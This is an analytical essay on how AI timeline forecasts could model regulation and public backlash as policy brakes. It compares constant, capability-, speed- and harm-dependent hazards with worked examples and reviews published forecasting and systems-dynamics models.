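# Regulation and public backlash as responses to AI progress in forecasts

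## How AI forecasts are made and where policy enters

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, called a milestone. The milestone that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters usually spread probability over many years instead of giving a single date. They report the median, which is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. They often also report the 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which they give it a 10% and a 90% chance.

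Forecast dates depend heavily on the milestone chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year difference comes from how the survey framed its questions, but the later milestone also requires businesses to put the machines to work. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and courtrooms could push back the 2116 date without changing the 2047 date.

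Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves as it approaches and passes AGI. It is separate from when AGI arrives, so someone can expect AGI late and still expect a short takeoff. Tom Davidson, who built a takeoff model for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, 25% less than one year, and 10% less than three months. Takeoff speed matters for policy because it determines how long a legislature has between seeing plainly disruptive AI and facing AI that outperforms everyone.

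### The main kinds of forecast

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate a measurable trend. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years and reach $100 trillion, which is most of the world economy. Another popular trend to extrapolate is the time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR. It is the length of coding task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Such trends already reflect whatever effect regulation had while the data came in, so extrapolating them assumes that regulation will continue to have about the same effect.

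Other forecasters model the inputs to AI progress, above all computing power ("compute") and research. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older example, has four parts: the compute that a transformative AI would need, progress in algorithms, investment in training, and the supply and cost of compute. A user who expects regulation could lower the investment or supply figures by hand, but has to choose the new values. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies a more complicated model and still gets more than 99% automation of AI research and development by 2035. That result holds "at current rates" of compute growth and algorithmic progress, so it assumes that no government changes those rates.

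Surveys and prediction markets collect expert judgement. One respondent may factor in a moratorium they expect while another ignores the possibility, and the published median mixes the two kinds of answer. Differences in definitions don't explain all of the spread in forecasts either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

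Some forecasts are written scenarios, which describe the future as a dated story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. Their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, and their medians were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland largely agreed that many of the very concrete events are individually unlikely, and said the team had tried to get the most important points right. Scenario writers have to decide what governments do, because a story in which AI upends the world and no official reacts would be hard to believe. *AI 2027* has two endings, a slowdown and a race.

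### Brakes and backlash

A policy brake is any law, official order, moratorium, agreement or politically forced pause that slows AI. One example would be a government order suspending work on the largest models for six months. A company's decision to stop training also slows AI, but it counts as a policy brake only if politicians pushed the company into it.

Regulation and public backlash affect a forecast differently depending on whether they slow the development of AI or its deployment. Limits on development, such as a treaty capping the compute anyone may use in a single training run, delay AGI itself. Limits on deployment restrict the use of existing models, as when only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, and mostly delay AI's effects. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats regulation as a limit on deployment. It considers regulation a very strong argument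 for a longer gap before AI spreads through the economy, and the source of much of the probability that the gap exceeds three years. The two kinds of limit can overlap, because a deployment limit that cuts revenue could also reduce the money available for the next model.

Backlash is public and political hostility to AI. Angry calls to a senator about lost jobs are backlash, but they lead to a brake only if somebody passes a bill or signs an order, which often doesn't happen. Brakes can also come without backlash, for instance when security officials restrict a model that most voters have never heard of.

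### How earlier models treated policy

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report set the pattern for much later work. Cotra started from a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative AI (one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution), using the human brain as a guide. In the model, better algorithms lower this requirement every year, while cheaper hardware and rising budgets make the largest training runs bigger. Transformative AI arrives when the largest training run meets the requirement, and the median arrival date was 2050. Cotra wrote in the report that the model did not account for outside events that might halt the normal course of AI research.

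One reader responded to Cotra's 2022 update by raising the possibility that regulation could delay AI progress by 20 years. In that case, the reader argued, every forecast that assumed no coordinated slowdown would look poor in hindsight, because it left out one of the largest factors. The reader granted that a forecast isn't misleading if it states this assumption up front.

The reply also raised a problem for compute-based models in particular, which treat access to large amounts of compute as the main constraint on AI. Chips come from a small number of factories that cost billions of dollars each, and governments can control such factories fairly easily. The scarcity that makes compute useful for forecasting AI progress therefore also makes it a good means of slowing that progress. Another reader answered that people would probably not react until it was too late. The 20-year delay was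 only an illustration, and the exchange didn't settle how likely such a delay is. It does show that the omission could matter more than most of the parameters forecasters argue about.

Davidson's takeoff model builds on Cotra's but drops the assumption that hardware and algorithms improve at a steady pace. Instead, spending on AI rises as AGI approaches, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. In the model, this automation shortens the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. GATE, a later model from the research group Epoch AI, combines AI development with a model of economic growth and also lets investment respond to what AI can do.

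Neither model includes a government that responds to AI progress. Davidson mentions deliberate slowdown in his text as one reason takeoff might last longer than five years, and he expects superintelligence within a year of AGI only if humanity doesn't choose to go slower. But his simulation includes investors' growing excitement about AI without officials' growing concern. This omission is understandable, because economists have standard equations for how research output responds to spending but nothing comparable for how parliaments respond to AI. Still, a forecast of what will actually happen will tend to give dates that are too early if it includes only the feedback that speeds up progress.

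### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes several of the people behind *AI 2027*, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it through 2026. It is probably the most detailed public model of its kind. It tracks a series of milestones, of which four matter here:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
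- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI that can do all AI research and makes human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the four to AGI, though the bar is higher.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional.

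The central quantity is effective compute, E = C × S, where C is the compute used in training and S is the efficiency of the software. Software improves according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where R is research effort, the product of research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and the rate at which the company can run experiments. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. With β above zero, each improvement makes the next proportional gain more expensive. Pulling the other way, a rise in E lets AI do more of the coding and improves its research taste, which raises R. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, better taste alone would be enough, once AI research is fully automated, to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last.

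A development brake would act on this system through C, or through the compute left over for experiments, which feeds R. The modellers supply the growth of compute and the human workforce as inputs, and allow for a slowdown as companies run into limits on chips, investment and energy. Since August 2026, the model has also explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, partly to estimate the effect of a policy of cutting compute. A user can therefore impose a brake and see the resulting delay, but no equation makes a brake more likely as E rises.

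A simplified model shows how forecasters arrive at dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone arrives in May 2028. If an official order held uplift constant for six months, the date would move back six months, but the formula doesn't include the probability of such an order.

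Lifland and Kokotajlo each enter their own parameter values into the model, then adjust the result for whatever the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were mistakes and limitations in the model that he couldn't identify in advance, and the possibility that training data would run short. Kokotajlo pushed the dates back by one year. Neither gave regulation as a main reason.

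The model's supplementary materials nevertheless implied that the forecasts included an adjustment for slowdowns with non-technical causes. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrected this, explaining that its authors had not thought much about the question and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It is therefore hard to say exactly what the earlier medians were forecasts of. These include the Automated Coder medians in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved to mid 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid 2030 for Lifland after coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

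Since August, the authors have made their forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, and they have edited the supplement to match. On that condition, the August medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They consider this more informative than trying to allow for various degrees of slowdown. That seems reasonable for a technical model, since readers can tell what the number means. But policymakers have other conditional questions too. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines change under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios, of which "as fast as feasible" is only one.

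The condition matters more now that the forecast dates are close. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The largest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli (2026) objects on technical grounds in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that even after AI research is automated, reaching expert-level ability in every field may require data that is slow to collect.

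The November paper also calls for an industry-wide pause, or at least substantial pacing, followed by an international agreement. Its 2027 date is conditional because it assumes that no such slowdown happens. Suppose someone accepts a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, and also sees a 25% chance that governments slow it enough to rule out that year. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. A model like this one can produce the 60%, but the 25% requires a separate estimate of what governments will do.

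## Outside shock or feedback: two ways to model a policy brake

A forecaster who puts that 25% into a model has to decide whether it depends on AI progress. The chance of a brake could be the same every year, like the chance of an earthquake, or it could rise in response to startling AI progress.

A policy brake is exogenous if its chance in a given year does not depend on the state of AI in the model. It is endogenous if its chance or strength depends on something that AI progress changes, such as capability, accidents or job losses. Epidemiologists use the same distinction. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) contrasts models where the modeller feeds in people's behaviour with models where behaviour responds to the simulated epidemic. In the second kind, rising deaths frighten people into having fewer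 contacts, deaths fall, and people relax again.

Whether a policy brake is an outside shock or feedback depends on what the model includes. In a model with no labour market, a law that laid-off workers campaigned for can only be an outside shock, even if AI caused the layoffs.

### The hazard

The hazard is the chance that a brake begins in the next unit of time or capability, given that none is in force. Let A be a capability index (a single number for how capable AI is), v the speed at which A rises, and H the recent harm from AI. The yearly hazard λ could then take any of these forms:

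- **Constant:** λ = c, for example 5% per year. The hazard could also follow the calendar, say by rising after elections, and the brake would still be exogenous.
- **Capability:** λ = v × f(A), where f(A) is the chance of a brake per step of capability.
- **Speed:** λ = v × g(A, v), where the chance per step is itself higher when steps come faster.
- **Harm:** λ = h(H), where H might count deaths in accidents or jobs lost.

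The functions f, g and h could rise smoothly or jump at a threshold. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) describes a COVID-19 model with a threshold. In the model's most likely scenario, restrictions switched on or off when projected deaths in a place crossed 8 per million people per day.

Forecasts may need different inputs for different AI policies. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to base safety and security measures on what AI can do, and workforce measures on observed effects such as displaced workers. A model of a government that took this advice would use a capability hazard for limits on training and a harm hazard for labour laws.

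The effect of speed is harder to predict. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that faster progress could galvanise policy attention, but also that AI could speed up without human institutions speeding up to a similar degree. Faster progress could therefore make a brake more likely in any given year while leaving fewer years in which to impose one.

### Correlation, common causes and forecasts

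Brakes and AI capability can increase together without any feedback between them. Suppose AI takes 20 years to reach AGI and the hazard of a brake starting is a constant 5% per year. The chance that at least one brake has started is then 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty. Brakes would become more common as AI improved, but only because both accumulate with time. The test for endogeneity is whether the hazard would have been different if AI had progressed faster or slower and everything else had stayed the same.

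A common cause can also make a policy brake look like a response to AI progress. For example, a war might lead a government to triple its military AI budget and ban the public release of new models. Capabilities would jump in the same year as the ban, but the same jump in peacetime would not have caused the ban.

AI might have partly caused the war, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that countries could see a rival's AGI as a near-existential threat with only a brief window to react. Partly for this reason, they put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% if the world is on course for AGI. Without the prospect of AGI, they lean towards roughly 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If they are right, some wartime brakes are endogenous, because AI progress helps cause the wars that lead to them.

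Officials may also respond to forecasts of AI rather than to AI itself. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters were recommending an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. A government that acted on this recommendation would be responding to systems that nobody had built yet.

A brake that responds to forecasts is only loosely tied to AI progress, because forecasts can change when AI doesn't. The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) moved the model's date for full automation of coding about three to five years later, and attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. One of the corrections fixed a bug, so a legislature that had set its policy by the earlier date would have been acting partly on a programming error.

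A policy brake prompted by a forecast can also make that forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law as a prediction that helped fulfil itself because chip companies planned around it. They note that AGI forecasts may instead provoke regulation that changes the trajectory. If a forecast of AGI in 2028 frightened governments into halting development for three years, it would be off by three years, even if it had been right about the technology.

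### Ten steps to AGI

Suppose AGI is ten equal steps of capability away. Without brakes, AGI arrives in 5 years in a fast world, where each step takes half a year, and in 20 years in a slow world, where each step takes 2 years. Every brake halts progress for 3 years, and progress then resumes at its old pace. No new brake can begin during a halt. The expected delay is therefore 3 years times the expected number of brakes.

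With a constant hazard of 5% per year, the fast world's 5 years of exposure give an expected 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 brakes and an expected delay of 0.75 years. The slow world's 20 years give an expected 20 × 0.05 = 1 brake and an expected delay of 3 years.

Next, suppose the hazard depends on capability, and is zero for the first five steps and 10% per step for the last five. Both worlds then have an expected 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 brakes and an expected delay of 1.5 years, because they go through the same steps.

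Finally, suppose the hazard again applies only to the last five steps but depends on speed. It is 20% per step in the fast world, where the public has little time to get used to each advance, and 5% in the slow one. In the fast world, the expected number of brakes is 5 × 0.20 = 1, and the expected delay is 3 years. In the slow world, the expected number is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the expected delay is 0.75 years.

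The table assumes the two worlds are equally likely. In the last two columns, a single draw is one year under constant hazard and one step under the other two.

| Hazard | Delay, fast world (years) | Delay, slow world (years) | Average delay (years) | AGI by year 5 | AGI by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Constant: 5% per year | 0.75 | 3 | 1.875 | 39% | 68% |
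| Capability: 10% per late step | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30% | 80% |
| Speed: 20% or 5% per late step | 3 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 16% | 89% |

The constant hazard and the speed hazard give the same average delay of 1.875 years, but the constant hazard delays the slow world more, while the speed hazard delays the fast world more. The constant hazard moves the expected dates to 5.75 and 23 years, which widens the gap between them, and the speed hazard moves them to 8 and 20.75 years, which narrows it. A forecaster who added the average delay to every date would be off by more than a year in both worlds, whichever hazard was correct.

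The choice matters most for the probability the forecast gives to the earliest dates. In this example, AGI can arrive by year 5 only if the world is fast, which has a 50% chance, and no brake occurs. Under the constant hazard, the probability of five years without a brake in the fast world is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the probability of AGI by year 5 is half that, or 39%. Under the speed hazard, the probability of no brake is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the probability of AGI by year 5 is 16%. The flat adjustment would give zero, which is wrong under every rule in the table.

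The choice of hazard also affects how forecasters should react to news. Suppose recent progress raises someone's probability of the fast world from 50% to 80%. Under the constant hazard, the average delay from brakes should fall from 1.875 years to 1.2, because the fast world leaves less time for a brake to occur. Under the speed hazard, the average delay should rise from 1.875 years to 2.55.

How much an endogenous brake slows each world depends on whether its hazard applies per step or per year. Suppose the capability hazard is 10% per year spent in the last five steps, instead of 10% per step. The fast world spends 2.5 years there and the slow world 10, so the expected delays are 0.75 and 3 years, the same as with the constant hazard. This could be the right model if each year of living with dangerous systems brings another chance of a scandal. The hazard per step makes more sense if each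 new advance sets off a new political fight.

The speed hazard also requires a strong political response. Progress in the fast world is four times as fast, but the yearly hazard over the last five steps is sixteen times as high (40% against 2.5%). If the yearly hazard rose only fourfold, the two worlds would have equal delays. If it rose less than that, the slow world would have the longer delay, even though faster progress provoked more opposition per year. Anyone who argues that fast AI progress will slow itself down therefore has to show that the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

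Published forecasts can treat some hazards as outside shocks and others as feedback from AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Their technical odds now look much too low, but their treatment of disruptions is still useful. They treated economic depressions as outside shocks, with a flat chance of about 0.5% per year, or 10% over twenty years, and assumed that half of them would cause enough delay to matter. They treated regulation as feedback and gave it a 30% chance of causing derailment, because they expected the odds of regulation to "rise massively" as machines that can think and talk got cheaper.

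After discussing wars, pandemics and depressions, they suggest that readers who expect AGI within five or ten years may want to cut the odds of derailment substantially. This is clearly right for depressions. It is partly right for regulation, since a three-year halt is unlikely to push a 2030 arrival past 2043. But a reader who wants to know how long the delay would be, and not just whether AGI would miss the 2043 deadline, should cut the allowance for regulation only if shorter timelines mean fewer policy brakes, and the speed hazard above implies that shorter timelines mean more of them.

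### The case for keeping brakes exogenous

The main argument for a constant hazard is the lack of data. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan simulated an epidemic 100 times with parameters they had chosen, then tried to recover those parameters from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of data. When the data covered only the first wave, their estimates of how people respond to risk were systematically biased, even though they were fitting the correct model to perfectly accurate death counts. The public's reaction lagged the risk by about the length of a wave, so the early data contained little information about it.

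AI forecasters are in a worse position. They don't know the correct model, and they have not yet seen a full cycle in which AI advances, governments halt it and the halt ends. They also have only one history to learn from, so they can't observe both the fast and slow worlds above. In that history, capability and the speed of progress have mostly risen together over time.

Endogenous models also have more free parameters. The constant hazard needs a rate and a duration. The speed hazard also needs a point at which the public starts to care and a rule for how much speed matters, and a harm hazard needs a forecast of harm. Timeline models already rely heavily on guesswork. The December 2025 update acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that uncertain parameters for the automation of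 research dominate the output of Davidson's takeoff model. Adding a few more guesses about politics could produce a date that looks precise but mostly reflects made-up numbers.

Many causes of legislation have little to do with AI. A recession, a change of government or a court ruling can decide whether a bill passes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that competition between states can also override pressure for a slowdown. If events like these explain most of the variation in when brakes begin, a constant hazard loses little accuracy and is much easier to understand.

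### Replies

A forecaster who uses a constant hazard of 5% per year is also making a guess about politics, because a constant rate assumes that AGI-level systems will alarm legislators no more than chatbots do. The lack of data makes it uncertain how strongly legislators will respond to AI progress, but it isn't evidence that progress will have no effect on them.

The best evidence that feedback improves forecasts comes from COVID-19. Rahmandad and colleagues compared 61 models that had forecast American deaths between April 2020 and March 2021, using 490,210 predictions made up to 20 weeks ahead. Models that simulated transmission without regular resets to match observed data did worse than curve-fitting models over shorter horizons, but better beyond four or five weeks. Models that allowed for how people would react also tended to make better long-range forecasts. The researchers then built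 a simple model in which perceived risk of death continuously changes transmission. It was about as accurate as the best existing models up to 20 weeks ahead, and the researchers identify the feedback as the key to predicting multiple waves.

According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that many transmission-based models substantially overestimated the spread, probably because individuals and governments reacted to worsening conditions. Takeoff models that leave out political reactions could overestimate AI progress in the same way.

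The COVID results support including feedback in the structure of a model, but they provide almost no evidence of how strong the feedback should be for AI. COVID modellers had weekly death counts from dozens of places and several waves to learn from, while AI forecasters have nothing comparable. People also had an immediate personal reason to avoid infection, which would have reduced contacts even without a government order.

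In Osi and Ghaffarzadegan's experiments, a model without feedback could fit the early data well and still be badly wrong after the first peak, so a good early fit is not much reassurance. Early on, even small samples of behavioural data, such as how much people were moving around, considerably improved the estimates. The equivalent for AI might be a record of bills, emergency orders and polls, along with the events that preceded them.

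A forecaster can include both politics and feedback by making the hazard a sum, such as 3% per year for unrelated political events plus an amount that rises with capability. Because little is known about the second term, it seems better to run the model with several values for it and publish all the results than to pick one. The simple constant is good enough if the early tail barely changes, but readers need to know about a drop like the one from 39% to 16% in the ten-step example.

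For some purposes, it makes sense to leave out a brake altogether. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* exclude any policy intervention by that government because officials are meant to use the scenarios to develop and test policy. Including a predicted response would defeat the purpose, since officials have yet to decide what the response should be. This reasoning doesn't extend to other governments, whose reactions British officials would still have to predict.

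### A law that waits for an accident

Some policy brakes become law on one date and are first used on another. Genewein and colleagues describe new legal regimes that require developers to pass gates, such as licences and mandatory evaluations, before scaling up further. They also argue that a large accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or legally infeasible. The two can combine. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2026 that lets a regulator suspend large training runs, and the regulator first uses that power in 2028, halting training for six months after an AI system causes a serious accident.

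Under the definitions above, the brake begins in 2028, because nothing slowed down before then. It is endogenous, because the order would not have been issued without the accident. The law matters because it changes how likely an accident is to lead to a brake. Say there is a 20% chance of a serious accident in a given year. Without the law, politicians impose a halt after one accident in ten, so the hazard is 2%. With the law, the regulator acts after half of them, so the hazard is 10%. If more capable AI doubles the chance of an accident, the hazard doubles in both cases, to 4% and 20%.

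The law itself may be exogenous or endogenous, depending on why the legislature passed it. It might have been a by-product of an unrelated election, a reaction to what AI could already do in 2026, or a precaution based on forecasts. None of these reasons would change whether the 2028 order counts as exogenous or endogenous. But if the law also forced developers to delay new models for testing from the day it passed, that delay would be a separate brake that began in 2026 and did not depend on the accident.

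A modeller who counted statutes instead of orders would wrongly date the halt to 2026, two years before training stopped. They would find no accident before that date, so the case would look like evidence that accidents don't cause policy brakes.

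## Trigger functions that link capability to regulation

A forecaster who wants the chance of a brake to depend on AI progress needs a trigger function, which converts the state of AI, usually the capability index A, into the hazard of a brake or into the brake's strength. AI forecasters have few worked examples to copy. Climate researchers have more, although Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* that almost all climate models treat policy as exogenous. A few published models make society respond to danger, and their equations can be adapted to AI fairly easily.

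### Thresholds and S-curves

The simplest trigger function is a threshold. With A* as the level that alarms legislators and h as the yearly hazard from then on:

λ = 0 if A < A*, and λ = h if A ≥ A*

In this model, legislators do nothing until AI can do a particular thing, such as run a company's accounts alone. After that, there is, say, a 20% chance each year that they halt AI development. The model describes a law with a numerical threshold well but a parliament poorly, because members get worried at different times.

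An S-curve lets the worry build gradually:

λ = h / (1 + e^(−w(A − m)))

Here h is the maximum hazard, m is the capability at which the hazard is half of h, and w is the steepness. Suppose AGI is at A = 10, h is 20% per year and m is 7. With w = 1, the hazard is 2.4% at A = 5, 10% at A = 7 and 17.6% at A = 9. With w = 3, it is 0.05% at A = 5 and almost 20% at A = 9, so the function behaves almost like a threshold.

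Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, used this curve for the cost that people perceive from global warming. They chose it because the public had responded slowly to warming so far and because they expected the climate to change more abruptly at higher temperatures. People in their model respond to a projected temperature, calculated by extending the trend of the past ten years in a straight line. When they responded only to the current temperature, they acted later and warming went well above 2°C. An AI modeller could replace A with projected capability, so that regulation would start earlier. If AI progress is accelerating, a straight-line projection will be too low, and officials who rely on it will still act late.

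### Accidents and grievance

If only accidents set off brakes, the hazard is the yearly number of serious accidents, r, times the chance q that any one of them leads to a brake, as in the earlier example of a law that waits for an accident. Here r depends on capability:

λ = q × r(A)

Suppose the expected number of accidents per year, r, is 0.1 this year and doubles every year, and each accident has a 20% chance, q, of triggering a brake. Over five years, the expected number of accidents is 3.1 and the expected number of brakes is 0.62, so the chance of at least one brake is 1 − e^(−0.62), or 46%. More than half of the expected brakes fall in the fifth year. The timing also depends partly on luck, since two worlds with identical AI can have their first bad accident years apart.

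This formula assumes that the public judges each accident on its own. A stock of grievance, G, drops that assumption. G jumps by some amount at each accident, and between accidents it fades:

dG/dt = −μG

The hazard then depends on G through a threshold or an S-curve. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, wrote an equation of this kind for a hypothetical river town. The town's awareness of flood risk jumps with each flood and then decays at 5% per year, so about half is gone after 15 years. The jump is half as large if the town raises its levees, because people feel protected. In the simulations, levees stopped the frequent small floods, awareness fell, people moved closer to the river, and the rare floods that still got through were catastrophic. A mild AI safety law could similarly calm the public while capability keeps rising.

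With a stock, the spacing of accidents matters. Let each accident add 1 to G, let half of G fade each year, and let a brake begin when G reaches 2. If accidents come every six months, G is 1 after the first, 1.7 after the second and 2.2 after the third, so the third sets off a brake. If they come every two years, G never gets above 1.34. If accidents come with steps of capability, as they might in the fast and slow worlds of the ten-step example, the same accidents cause a brake only where progress is fast. This is one way to make the yearly hazard rise more than proportionally with the speed of progress, as the speed hazard requires.

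A single fading rate for public memory is probably too simple. *Improving Representation of Collective Memory in Socio-hydrological Models* surveyed 683 people on the Ningxia floodplain in China and found that memory of floods fades through two channels, conversation and physical records. A model with both channels fitted the survey answers better. For AI, talk about an accident might die down within months while court cases and official inquiries sustain part of the grievance for years.

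### How a brake ends

A trigger function determines when a brake begins, and the modeller needs another rule for when it ends. Suppose AGI is five years away at the current speed and a brake halves that speed. If the brake expires after one year, it delays AGI by six months. If it is permanent, it delays AGI by five years. If it lasts until G falls from 2.2 to 1, which takes about 14 months without further accidents, it delays AGI by about seven months. The last rule can also produce stop-and-go policy, because grievance fades while the brake prevents accidents, and the brake then lifts and accidents resume.

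Moore and colleagues used two parameters to model how policy persists. Status quo bias is the tendency of political institutions to leave things as they are. When it is higher, policy needs a larger majority to change and changes more slowly, whether it is getting stricter or looser. With political interest feedback, each policy change makes the next one easier or harder. Texas's support for wind power, for example, created an industry that lobbied to keep the support. A licensing law for AI might create a profession of auditors who defend it, or it might push AI companies to organise against any extension. In a model with high status quo bias, restrictions start late and end late, so a forecast can give them a low probability and still expect a long delay if they occur.

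### The AI Safety Camp model

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, June 2026) is one of the fuller public attempts to put these pieces together for AI. It came out of the 2026 round of AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and describes a simulation built from stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which add to or subtract from them. The team wrote causal stories in plain English, checked them against existing research, drew them as diagrams and turned the diagrams into equations.

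The model has three layers. The bottom layer, reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into the perception layer, which covers present and future harms. Perception feeds into the response layer, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into reality by limiting capability growth.

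Four sets of feedbacks run through these layers. First, greater capability brings better tools and more investment, which increase capability further. Second, better AI helps safety research, both as a tool and as something to study, but more capable systems are harder to control. Third, capability causes loss of control and harm to society, which raise public grievance. That grievance leads to regulation, which slows capability growth. This third loop contains the model's trigger function. Fourth, activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

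Every variable runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means "full AGI", and WillPetillo and colleagues say that many of the model's assumptions break down there. This is a problem for forecasters because the timing of a brake matters most just before AGI. The scale also has no units. Nobody can tell whether this year's AI systems are at 0.4 or 0.7, so nobody can check the simulated path against the real one.

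The model also smooths accidents into an "incident rate", which works like an expected value. Its makers acknowledge that the harms that raise grievance are often headline events at unpredictable times. Smoothing can change whether a brake occurs. Suppose accidents come at an average rate of 0.2 per year, each adds 1 to grievance, half of the grievance fades each year, and a brake begins at 0.8. In a smoothed model, grievance rises towards 0.29 and never reaches the threshold. With separate accidents, the first one triggers a brake, and the chance of at least one accident within five years is 63%.

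WillPetillo and colleagues corrected the model using their own sense of which outcomes were plausible, reconsidering the logic whenever the output looked wrong. This makes the output weak evidence about what will happen, since it partly reflects what they already expected. They mostly agree, and treat the output as a consistency check on the causal diagram. They answer the objection that precise numbers make vague ideas look settled by saying that having to choose numbers exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed. This helps the people who build a model, but not someone who sees only the finished graph. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters to see whether the results hold, so it is hard to know which results depend on particular settings.

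WillPetillo and colleagues find that the path from capability to law has many steps, each of which loses some of the signal and adds delay. Suppose an accident has to become known, anger the public, put pressure on politicians and produce a law. If each of these four steps passes on half the signal it receives, only a sixteenth gets through. They therefore see value in transparency laws that look too mild to matter, since these could help the government respond faster to a later accident. Some steps could also amplify the signal, for example if the public overreacts or politicians go further than voters ask.

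### When regulation catches up with capability

The same project produced a much smaller model in which capacity drives its own growth and a limiter slows it. The outcome depends on the rate at which the gap between capacity and the limiter adds to the limiter, divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. If this ratio is below 1, capacity grows exponentially. If it is exactly 1, capacity grows linearly, and if it is above 1, capacity levels off.

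The following equations are a reconstruction that gives this result, and the original may differ. Let C be capacity (not compute, as in the AI Futures Model) and R the limiter, in the same units:

dC/dt = a(C − R)

dR/dt = k(C − R)

The gap C − R is the capability that regulation does not yet restrain. Only this part feeds further growth, at rate a, and society turns it into new restraint at rate k. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

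d(C − R)/dt = (a − k)(C − R)

so the gap changes exponentially at rate a − k. If k is below a, the gap grows, and capability grows exponentially with it. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and C rises by the same amount every year. If k is above a, the gap closes, and C levels off at its starting value plus a/(k − a) times the starting gap.

If C starts at 1 and R at 0, with a = 0.5 per year and k = 1 per year, C levels off at 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. The table shows results for other values of k, assuming that AGI is at C = 5.

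| k (per year) | Path of capability | Final level | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | None | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | Exponential | None | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | Straight line | None | 8 |
| 0.6 | Levels off | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Levels off | 2 | Never |

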